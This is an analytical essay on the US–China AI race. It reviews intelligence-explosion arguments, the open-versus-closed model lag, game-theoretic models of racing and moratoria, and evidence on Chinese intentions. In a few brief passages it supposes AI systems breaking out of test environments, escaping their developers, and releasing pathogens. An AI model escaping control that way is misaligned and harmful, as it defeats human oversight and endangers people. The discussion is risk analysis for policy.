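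Even before the latest systems appeared, AI researchers were divided over whether automated research would greatly accelerate technological progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked them about the argument that it would make progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument about as likely as not to be broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance of explosive progress within two years of AI matching people at every task was only 20 percent.

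### What a sudden lead could do

If technology advanced ten times as fast in the leading country, a two-year lead could be worth up to twenty years of ordinary progress. The other country might know which countermeasures it needed but lack the time to build them. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who fear that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence.

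MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that make more robots. They estimate that a $100,000 robot working around the clock could earn back its price in less than six months, so the number of robots might double about twice a year. The first country to have an industrial explosion could build sensors and interceptors in numbers that are impossible today. It could also build drones the size of a large beetle, and one for every person on Earth would fit in a single aircraft hangar.

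But the leader would also have to build a great deal, and its rival would probably notice. AI may also speed up progress last in the fields a disarming strike needs most, such as submarine hunting, which requires equipment in the water and trials at sea. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and they point out that a century's worth of overall progress is possible even if some fields hardly move. Meanwhile, the country that is behind could still retaliate if only a few of its existing weapons survived.

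Chan and colleagues single out cyberspace as an area where an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. This is easier to believe than a sudden breakthrough in submarine hunting, because new software doesn't have to be built in factories. However, they also expect cyber defences to improve as fast as AI does. A country with a much better AI could find the vulnerabilities in its own systems before its rival did, but the rival could use its AI to do the same.

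Fearon takes this possibility more seriously than the others. If one country could block every cyberattack on its forces while disabling the enemy's communications, it might gain a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a while. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both countries were good at getting into each other's systems, neither could be sure that its weapons would work. He thinks this might make both a little less willing to start a war.

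A lead in AI could therefore decide who wins a battle over Taiwan without letting the winner dictate terms to the loser's government. Fearon himself warns that China could use AI-guided missiles to disable American forces at the start of such a war. That advantage would be valuable, but much smaller than the one Aschenbrenner describes.

### Inventing AI and using it

The country that leads in a technology doesn't always benefit most from it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies such as electricity and computers shift the balance of power when a country adopts them throughout its economy. In the late nineteenth century, American companies in many industries adopted new machine tools, and the country trained enough engineers to use them well. Ding thinks this did more to make the United States the leading economy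 than being first in any one industry. A century later, Japan led the world in memory chips and consumer electronics but didn't overtake the United States, where businesses in more industries used computers.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar idea to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Better models arrive quickly, but companies then have to build useful products, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get most of the benefit of electric motors because they had to reorganise production around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades as well. If they are right, how well each country uses AI models will matter much more than a lead of a few months in building them.

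Even if an AI produced a brilliant plan for coordinating swarms of drones, people would still have to build the factories, write the procedures and train the units, and Fearon points out that people in large organisations disagree about thousands of such choices. He thinks AI's biggest military effect may be on which country can make its defence industry much more productive. That would favour a country that is good at manufacturing and reorganising, even if another country built the best model. Mueller's suggestion that China might let the Americans get to AGI first and then put it to better use depends on this being true.

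People who expect an intelligence explosion can reasonably reply that Ding's history is about technologies that needed skilled people to spread them, whereas AGI would itself be a source of skilled labour. A company that lacked engineers could use AI engineers, and AI managers could direct human workers until there were enough robots. This could greatly shorten delays in adoption, but it wouldn't remove those caused by law, politics or distrust. Generals may be especially slow to hand control to systems that have broken out of their test environments.

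Recent wars suggest that using a technology early and well can bring real but limited gains. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russian advances. He expects better surveillance and targeting to generally favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. Human pilots have flown many of the drones, so these examples are only partly about AI. The 2025 airfield attack damaged some of Russia's nuclear-capable long-range bombers, which shows that cheap drones can reach part of a great power's nuclear force. But the attack was far from disarming Russia, which kept its missile submarines and land-based missiles.

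### How long leads last

Leads in AI have so far been short. The best evidence comes from comparing closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI publishes several estimates:

| What Epoch AI compared | Date of estimate | How far the best open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
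| Overall capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The May estimate is an average since January 2026 and uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag has widened slightly since October 2025. The larger figures for cyber and furniture come from different tests, so they don't show that the overall gap has kept growing.

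Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, though the gap between open and closed models is not the same as the gap between China and the United States. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the true difference could be smaller or larger.

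Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. It concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The essay acknowledges that the private tests may have made Chinese models look worse, because some testers ran them through outside companies that may not have run them well. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, criticises Epoch and the US government's testing centre for using simple standard set-ups when developers train their models to work with more elaborate coding tools.

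Measuring the gap in months can also make it look smaller than it is. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found in June that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models that companies use internally, where Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to begin.

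At today's pace, a lead of four to eight months is not enough to transform a country's armed forces. In an intelligence explosion, it could be worth far more. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two economies on the same growth path, one a single unit of time ahead. If both grow at a constant rate, so that each has size e^t at time t, the leader is always about 2.7 times as large. If growth keeps accelerating, so that each has size e^(t²), the leader is about 20 times as large at time 1 and 150 times as large at time 2, even though the follower is still only one unit of time behind.

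The country that is behind might catch up by copying. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any advantage short-lived, and Anthropic already accuses Chinese companies of training models on its models' answers. But running a stolen model takes chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches top researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company will have enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of them. If the Foreign Affairs estimate is right that American companies have 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies have 10 percent, Chinese companies could run only about a seventh as many copies of the same model. China would therefore still fall behind in the amount of research it could do, even though theft would keep the quality of its AI from falling behind.

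### What would settle the question

Some of the uncertainty could shrink before anyone builds AGI. AI companies know how much computing power their experiments need and how much faster their research has become, and Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on both. An intelligence explosion would look more likely if research sped up greatly without requiring much larger experiments, and less likely if AI wrote nearly all the code but models still improved at about the usual pace.

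Even an intelligence explosion would prove Fearon wrong only if AI started solving the particular problems he considers intractable. Navies could test whether new AI systems can track their own submarines, including when the crews use decoys, and governments could have AI agents attack copies of their launch systems. Much of this testing would be secret, and tracking one's own submarines wouldn't guarantee being able to track another country's. But repeated failures would be good evidence that a disarming strike was still far away.

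If Fearon is right, the case for racing is much weaker. A country that came second would lose markets, influence and perhaps some battles, but its government would survive, so it would have little reason to accept a serious risk of losing control of its AI in order to come first. The stakes of the rivalry would also be lower, and Chinese leaders, for example, would have less reason to consider a preventive attack.

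Loss of control could still be a grave danger, and Fearon says he has no considered view on it. Nuclear deterrence works on governments because they have cities to lose, but an AI system that had escaped its developers would have none. The pathogens Fearon fears from terrorists would be just as dangerous if an AI system released them.

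## What game theory says about racing and restraint

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers have used it to work out when a self-interested country should race for advanced AI and when it should hold back. Their answers depend mainly on how much the winner would gain, on which Aschenbrenner and Fearon disagree, and on how bad it would be to lose control of the winning system. Researchers have to assume values for both, and their models then show what a rational government would do if it shared those assumptions.

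### Skimping on safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

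A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins.

More enmity makes a disaster more likely, and so, in most cases, do more teams. More surprisingly, so does more information. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. The formulas then give these results:

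| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. Cutting its safety from 1 to 0.9 would add 5 percentage points to that chance, but it would also add a 10 percent risk of disaster to the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team keeps its safety at 1.

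When both teams know everything, a team with a narrow lead can see that its rival might overtake it by cutting corners, so it cuts corners first. At an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.25 chooses a safety level of only 0.25, while a team with a lead of 1 or more can be completely safe. This is a formal version of Aschenbrenner's point that a narrow lead leaves no margin for safety. Friendlier rivals take fewer risks. Halving the enmity lowers the 33 percent risk to 19 percent and the 42 percent risk to 23 percent.

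The result may be weaker evidence against the openness that Kreps recommends than it seems. These teams learn how capable their rivals are, not whether their rivals are holding back. They also choose only once, so they can't respond to anything they see.

### First place against a shared danger

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive A, while the other will receive a smaller amount, B, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Whenever either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

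A country that accelerates against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, it is a coordination game, with the same structure as the trust dilemma.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.2 × 60, or 12. The payoffs to one country are:

| What the countries do | Small danger (c = 5) | Large danger (c = 20) |
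|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 77 | 62 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 50 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 53 | 38 |

A country does better to accelerate with the small danger, whatever its rival does, but with the large one it does better to be careful if its rival is careful (70, against 62 for accelerating).

If the rival accelerates, however, a country gains 12 by accelerating too, no matter how large c is, because the rival has already exposed both countries to the danger. In this model, restraint is therefore never rational against a rival that is certain to race. But when the danger is greater, a country can rationally be careful with less confidence that its rival will be careful too. Abraham and colleagues don't calculate how much confidence it needs, but their payoffs imply that a country should be careful if the chance that its rival will be careful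 is above 12/c, which is 60 percent when c is 20 and 12 percent when c is 100.

These results assume that accelerating makes a country more likely to finish first. Abraham and colleagues point out that haste could instead slow it down by causing small accidents and a public backlash.

### When AGI takes years to arrive

Because governments can revise their choices as they go, each can punish the other for cheating. Each country could hold back for as long as the other did, and race permanently if the other ever cheated, a strategy game theorists call a "grim trigger". In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, it works only if nobody knows which round will be the last. If both sides knew, each would cheat in the final round, when no punishment could follow. Expecting that, each would cheat in the round before, and so on back to the start.

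The game ends when AGI arrives, but nobody knows when that will be. Abraham and colleagues therefore give each round a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case both countries collect what they have earned from ordinary AI.

With the small danger in the table, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. We assume that in a round without AGI, each country earns 3 if both are careful and 1 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 4. If p, the chance that a round passes without AGI, is 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 97 in the long run and cheating is worth about 78. If p is 0.5, cheating is worth slightly more, at 73.5 compared with 73. An agreement could therefore hold for years and then fail as AGI came closer, even if nobody had changed their mind about the danger.

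The example also assumes that two careful countries earn more from ordinary AI than two hasty ones. That could be true if haste made both countries overspend or caused accidents that drove customers away, but Abraham and colleagues offer no measurements. The threat of punishment works only if each country can tell when the other has cheated.

### A model of a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Two states each decide whether to pause or race, and five quantities determine the result:

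| Symbol | Quantity | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap: how far one state is ahead in computing power, research and economic size | 0 if the states are equal, with no upper limit |
| W | Winner's advantage | From 0 (winning brings no special benefit) to 1 (winner takes all) |
| C | Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, compared with the value of a safe win | Can be greater than 1 |
| σ | Uncertainty about the technology | The higher it is, the less the capability gap decides who wins |
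| s | Safety level | 1 for a state that pauses, 0.85 for one that races |

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W and a catastrophe is worth −C. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its system. A state's expected payoff is:

chance of winning × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + chance of losing × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

Here s₁ is the state's own safety level and s₂ is its rival's. The second part includes C because the danger is shared.

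Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B is (1 − s)/σ. If σ is 0.1, B is 1.5, which raises an even chance of winning to about 82 percent, or odds of about 4.5 to 1.

The model has four thresholds for C, two for each state. Above its cooperation threshold, a state pauses if its rival pauses. Above its unilateral threshold, it pauses even if its rival races. If L is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, the thresholds are:

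cooperation threshold = W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^−B) × L − 1

unilateral threshold = sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

Depending on where C falls, the states are in one of four "worlds". In Preemption, both race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, it is stable for both to race or for both to pause, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

### Two equal rivals

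If the United States and China are equally capable, L is 0.5 and both have the same thresholds. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the cooperation threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. The unilateral threshold is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9. Both thresholds fall if the winner gains less:

| Outcome | Winner takes all (W = 1) | Smaller advantage (W = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 0.8 |
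| Trust decides | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 5.9 |

When the winner takes all, a C of 0 means that losing control of superintelligence is no worse than losing the race safely. A C of 1 means that losing control is worse than losing the race safely by as much as losing the race safely is worse than winning. A government that took "Better dead than Red" literally would have a C of 0 or less, and it would race. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone might put C at 10 or 100, and they would pause whatever the other country did.

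Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons would protect the loser implies a lower W. If W were below about 0.39, each of two equal rivals would pause if the other did, even if C were 0. More uncertainty also helps because it makes a state that cuts corners less sure of winning. With W at 1, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

### How sure each side must be

If C lies between the two thresholds, each government has to judge whether the other will pause. When C is 2 and the winner takes all, the payoffs, with the United States first, are:

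| C = 2, W = 1 | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.06, 0.45 |
| **US races** | 0.45, −0.06 | 0.13, 0.13 |

If China pauses, the United States gains only 0.05 by pausing as well. If China races, pausing costs the United States 0.19. American leaders should therefore pause only if they think China is nearly four times as likely to pause as to race. Roussel and colleagues don't calculate how sure each side must be, but their payoff function gives these figures:

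| Cost of losing control (C) | Confidence needed if W = 1 | Confidence needed if W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 42% |
| 3 | 48% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 5% |

An unreliable partner does the most damage when C is only slightly above the cooperation threshold. Suppose Chinese leaders think the winner takes all, and news lowers their confidence in an American pause from 85 to 60 percent. If they put C at 2, they should switch from pausing to racing. If they put C at 5, they should keep pausing, even if they think the United States is 75 percent likely to cheat. How much American unpredictability weakens the case for an agreement therefore depends on how dangerous Chinese leaders think superintelligence is.

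### When one country is ahead

Now suppose one country is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning if both race or both pause (a gap of 0.2, with W at 1 and σ still at 0.1). The leader then pauses whatever its rival does once C is above about 1.4. The laggard has much less to lose by racing, so it pauses only if C is above about 3.6. Between those values, the laggard races alone, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

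In the model, the leader chooses one-sided restraint out of self-interest, even though people who favour competition warn about it. The leader still has a 62 percent chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race. A leader with a smaller lead, or less fear of losing control, would keep racing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea that laggards take more risks. It found that being behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. In each round of its game, two unsafe players earned more than two safe ones, but risk accumulated over the whole race. Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe could each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Playing unsafely was therefore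 worse for both once the total risk passed about 13 percent. Players in an experiment have far less at stake than governments do, so the result is only suggestive.

### Whether one country's restraint makes anyone safer

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker conclusion that both players in an AGI race may deploy even though they expect a net loss. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". In the model, the race has already begun, and each player decides when to deploy. The winner takes nearly everything, but a catastrophe harms both players equally, whoever causes it. That harm therefore cancels out when a player compares deploying first with waiting. Tan also finds that a worse catastrophe makes the suicide region larger.

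Tan attributes the difference from the RAND model to timing. Abraham and colleagues study countries that can still choose not to start racing, whereas in Tan's model the opponent is already accelerating. Once a rival accelerates, the danger also cancels out when the RAND payoffs are compared, so the gain from joining in stayed at 12 however large the danger became.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the harm from a catastrophe does affect whether a state should pause alone, because a state that pauses might still win. Against an equal rival that races, it wins 18 percent of the time, and those wins are safe, so pausing alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12 percent. That small reduction justifies a pause if the catastrophe would be bad enough, which is why the model has a unilateral threshold. Tan's pessimism is warranted if a state that pauses has no chance of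 winning, or if the loser would go on to build an equally dangerous system.

Tan also expects smaller disasters to be a weak deterrent, since they leave the winner's prize intact. Tan recommends making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the winner's gains. Liability might restrain a company, but no court could make the United States or China pay. Sharing the gains is more relevant to governments because it lowers W, although the loser would have to believe that the winner would share.

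*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay published in August 2026, is more optimistic. In its model, each country's payoff is 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. A safe winner gains as much as the loser loses, and both suffer if the winner loses control. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of losing control passes 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The essay replies to Hunter Ash, who wrote that restraint couldn't work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". In the essay's model, the threshold would be 50 percent if losing control were no worse than losing the race.

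However, at a risk of exactly 10 percent, a government would have to be certain that its rival would pause. By the essay's payoffs, it would need 63 percent confidence at a 15 percent risk and 44 percent at a 20 percent risk. The essay acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part. One reader disputed the payoffs, arguing that an ageing leader who expected superintelligence to extend lives might see a long pause as a heavy loss.

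The essay also uses "pause" differently from Roussel and colleagues. In their model, states that pause can still win the race safely, so their "moratorium" is closer to careful development than to a ban. Under a true ban, a country that cheated would be sure to finish first. If the ban were worth 0.5 to each country, midway between victory and defeat, it would be stable only if C were above about 2.3, compared with 1.6 in their model.

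Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds the possibility of sabotage. In his first game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by undermining the other. The prospect of "wonder weapons", the chance to strike first and repeated play all make matters worse. Repeated play helped cooperation in the earlier RAND model, so its effect depends on what the two countries can do to each other in the meantime. Root finds room for cooperation only after adding dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology.

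A model without any such danger produces a race almost automatically. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any pause that the rival doesn't match makes the country less secure, so both countries cut safety work to the minimum. The formula may fairly describe officials who think only about relative power, but it leaves out the danger that could change their minds.

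### Watching a rival and responding

In real races, developers can speed up, slow down and react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that do this while safety research advances at a steady pace. The companies are safe as long as the more advanced one stays within what safety research can handle. The further it goes beyond that point, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits.

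Racing is the only equilibrium if the danger is low, and if it is high the only one is "pacing", in which evenly matched companies advance no faster than safety research. Both are possible at intermediate levels. For example, if racing makes both companies' profits grow by 10 percent a year and safety research moves at half their top speed, pacing lowers their annual growth by 5 percentage points. Both are then better off pacing together once racing carries a risk equivalent to more than 5 percent a year.

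A leader that follows the pacing strategy may go some distance beyond what is safe, but it then stops and lets its rival catch up. American companies might accept letting one another catch up, but a president who had promised to stay ahead of China would find it much harder to let China do so. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but they built the model for companies that maximise profits.

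Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a company can improve its models for months before its rival finds out, it can gain a larger lead by cheating. Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy had the opposite effect, because their teams couldn't respond to what they learned. When rivals can respond, each holds back partly because the other would notice if it didn't. Inspections are therefore more useful in a long contest than in a final sprint, when there may be no time to react.

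### What the models leave out

The worked figures for equal rivals depend on simplifications that Roussel and colleagues largely acknowledge. Each state moves once, and the race ends when somebody builds superintelligence. The model includes no third country and no option to continue with extra precautions. It also has no means of verification, so it takes a government's confidence in its rival as an input.

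In the model, the states also agree about C. Suppose instead that American leaders put it at 3 and Chinese leaders at 1, that the two countries have equal capabilities, and that the winner takes all. China races whatever the United States does, because 1 is below its cooperation threshold. The United States would pause if China did, but 3 is too low to make it pause alone, so both race. Persuading one government of the danger may achieve nothing until the other is persuaded too.

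The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, but an American president faces elections every four years and governs a country whose companies compete with one another. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), dividing the same resources among more companies makes the industry spend more on speed and less on safety. Once the market passes a critical size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not by itself change those incentives.

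The 15 percent risk is also an assumption, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which estimates varied widely. Their formulas use this figure to set both how dangerous racing is and how much speed a state gains from it. With W and σ at their original values, a 5 percent risk would put the thresholds for equal rivals at about 2.9 and 5.2, while a 30 percent risk would put them at about 0.6 and 21. A higher risk widens the range in which trust matters because, in the model, it also brings more speed. That link may not hold in practice, since skipping an important test might save only a week and add a great deal of danger.

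### Which inputs could be measured

The speed gained by neglecting safety is the easiest input to measure. AI companies know how many weeks their tests and security work add, and Anthropic has disclosed one delay of at least six weeks. Epoch AI's comparisons give a rough idea of the capability gap, although nobody knows how to convert a lag of several months into a chance of winning. Incident records could show whether AI systems are becoming harder to control, but they wouldn't give the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

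C, by contrast, is a judgement about what matters. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see losing control as costly. They cite the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year and Biden's order on AI safety. But Trump has since rescinded that order. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the same model, concedes that investment and official rhetoric suggest the major powers still see more to gain from racing.

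Crisis exercises could test this by asking officials how much risk of losing control they would accept to turn certain defeat into victory. If the winner takes all, an official who would accept at most a 10 percent risk has a C of 9, and one who would accept up to 40 percent has a C of 1.5. For equal rivals with the original values, leaders who would accept no more than about 10 percent should pause whatever the other side does, and those who would accept more than about 39 percent should race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang feared that governments would accept a double-digit risk to avoid falling behind. If the most they would accept was below about 39 percent, those governments would still do better to pause if they trusted each other enough.

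## Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The United States has less to fear from holding back if China isn't trying to build superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that any race had begun. They define racing by a state's main purpose, so China could have companies that hope to build superintelligence without the state itself racing. China's government, companies and army may also have different goals, so evidence about one can mislead people about the others.

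### What the government has asked for

In 2017 China's State Council, or cabinet, set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed many people in Washington. Its later plans are mostly about using AI. The AI Plus initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI strategy, aims to spread AI through factories, schools, hospitals and laboratories. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the strategy never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 mentions general AI but commits the country only to "explore development paths" for it.

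The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. In an article for the state newspaper People's Daily, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Officials who think this way probably care more about using AI widely than about inventing the best model. That is close to Jeffrey Ding's view that technologies change the balance of power mainly through wide use.

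The government's use of computing power also suggests that China isn't racing to superintelligence. A state-led attempt to reach AGI by training ever larger models would need to bring a great many chips together, and Transformer found no concerted move to do so. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that Beijing was instead trying to get more computing power to companies of all sizes. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and wrote that most of the government's influential advisers weren't convinced that AGI was imminent or that current methods would be enough to reach it.

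After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, China limited imports of the chip to help its own chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The limits would make sense if Beijing were preparing for a long contest in which it couldn't rely on American suppliers. If it expected the next few years to be decisive, it would presumably want every chip it could get.

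CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disputes the idea that China has chosen adoption over AGI. It argues that the state is pursuing both and funding several routes to AGI at once. These include large language models, AI modelled on the brain, systems that connect AI to human brains, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Many leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely route. If they are right, putting today's AI into robots and factories could also help China develop AGI, even under a strategy that never mentions AGI.

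CSET makes a good case that the Chinese state wants AGI, but says less about whether the state is rushing to build it first. Governments have funded fusion research for decades without racing, and spreading money over several approaches is more typical of a long research programme than of a race.

Chinese regulation is also mixed evidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the government began work on a broad AI law in 2023, that a 2024 resolution drafted by Xi Jinping and other leaders proposed a system for overseeing AI security, and that Chinese experts launched a counterpart to Western AI safety institutes in 2025 with official support. Companies must also keep their models within political red lines, so the government is willing to burden its own industry. But a censored model can still be highly capable, and few Chinese companies had published safety test results by 2025. The rules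 show that Beijing wants control over AI services, but it could also want the most powerful models.

### What the companies want

Brookings names two exceptions to the general Chinese lack of interest in AGI: Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, who has set out a roadmap to superintelligence. Transformer adds the head of Zhipu. These are important exceptions because the three companies make some of China's best models.

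Chinese AI companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. America's four largest cloud companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Zhipu's fundraising doesn't show what Alibaba could afford, because Alibaba can pay for AI out of its other businesses. Still, US export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American ones on computing power. Brookings argues that they compete on efficiency, adoption and physical products instead.

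Storing a model's weights less precisely saves computing power. Cutting each weight from 16 bits to 4 reduces the memory the weights need by three quarters. Moonshot has built this into training, so its model still reasons well at the lower precision. A company with few chips needs such methods whether it wants to sell a cheap chatbot or build superintelligence. If chips became plentiful, the same methods would let it do more with them.

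### Copying American models

The companies may also be saving money through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar activity. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of models such as Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The ministry added that many AI companies use distillation, which seems to defend the practice rather than deny it, and that the United States wanted a monopoly.

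The accusations of distillation come from competing companies and a rival government, but they are best placed to see who is sending suspicious requests to American models. If they are right, Chinese companies badly want to keep up and are willing to break American companies' rules to do it, but that isn't evidence of a state plan to reach superintelligence first. Distillation is also better for catching up than for overtaking, because it copies answers from a model that already exists.

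Brookings thinks distilling American models explains only part of China's AI progress, since Chinese laboratories publish real innovations that American AI leaders recognise. People who think distillation explains most of that progress have a harder time arguing that China is about to win, because a country that depends on its rival's models can't easily get ahead of them.

### The armed forces

The public evidence about China's army is the hardest to interpret. In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, told the UN Security Council that AI must stay under human control and that countries should prevent lethal weapons that operate without human intervention. CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons* notes that he also cited China's 2021 position paper, which called for rules on military AI. These statements by diplomats leave the army wide discretion.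 For instance, a ban might still allow a drone that chose its own target after a soldier launched it, depending on how negotiators defined "intervention".

Kennedy (2025), in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, asserts that China's fusion of civilian and military technology is fuelling an "AI-powered buildup". Kahl and Mitre also think this fusion helps China. But armies can use AI to guide missiles, sort satellite images and coordinate drones without anything close to superintelligence. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and that increase wasn't part of a race to superintelligence. A Chinese military build-up would make a war over Taiwan more dangerous whether or not China's military is pursuing AGI.

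### An American story

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race began as an American story. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his reasoning that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He thinks the only real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. Rendall and colleagues accept much of this and add that secrecy and controls on technology haven't yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race.

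*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces who has claimed that the US is in an AI race with China and what they wanted. One of the four describes the findings in an article for Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned about Chinese competition. Opponents of a 2024 California bill on AI safety testing said it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, including as a reason to loosen copyright rules.

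People have also used the story of an AI race to argue for opposite policies. Biden's officials used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China, and Nvidia and Trump's advisers have used it to justify selling American chips abroad. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race framing a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them government support.

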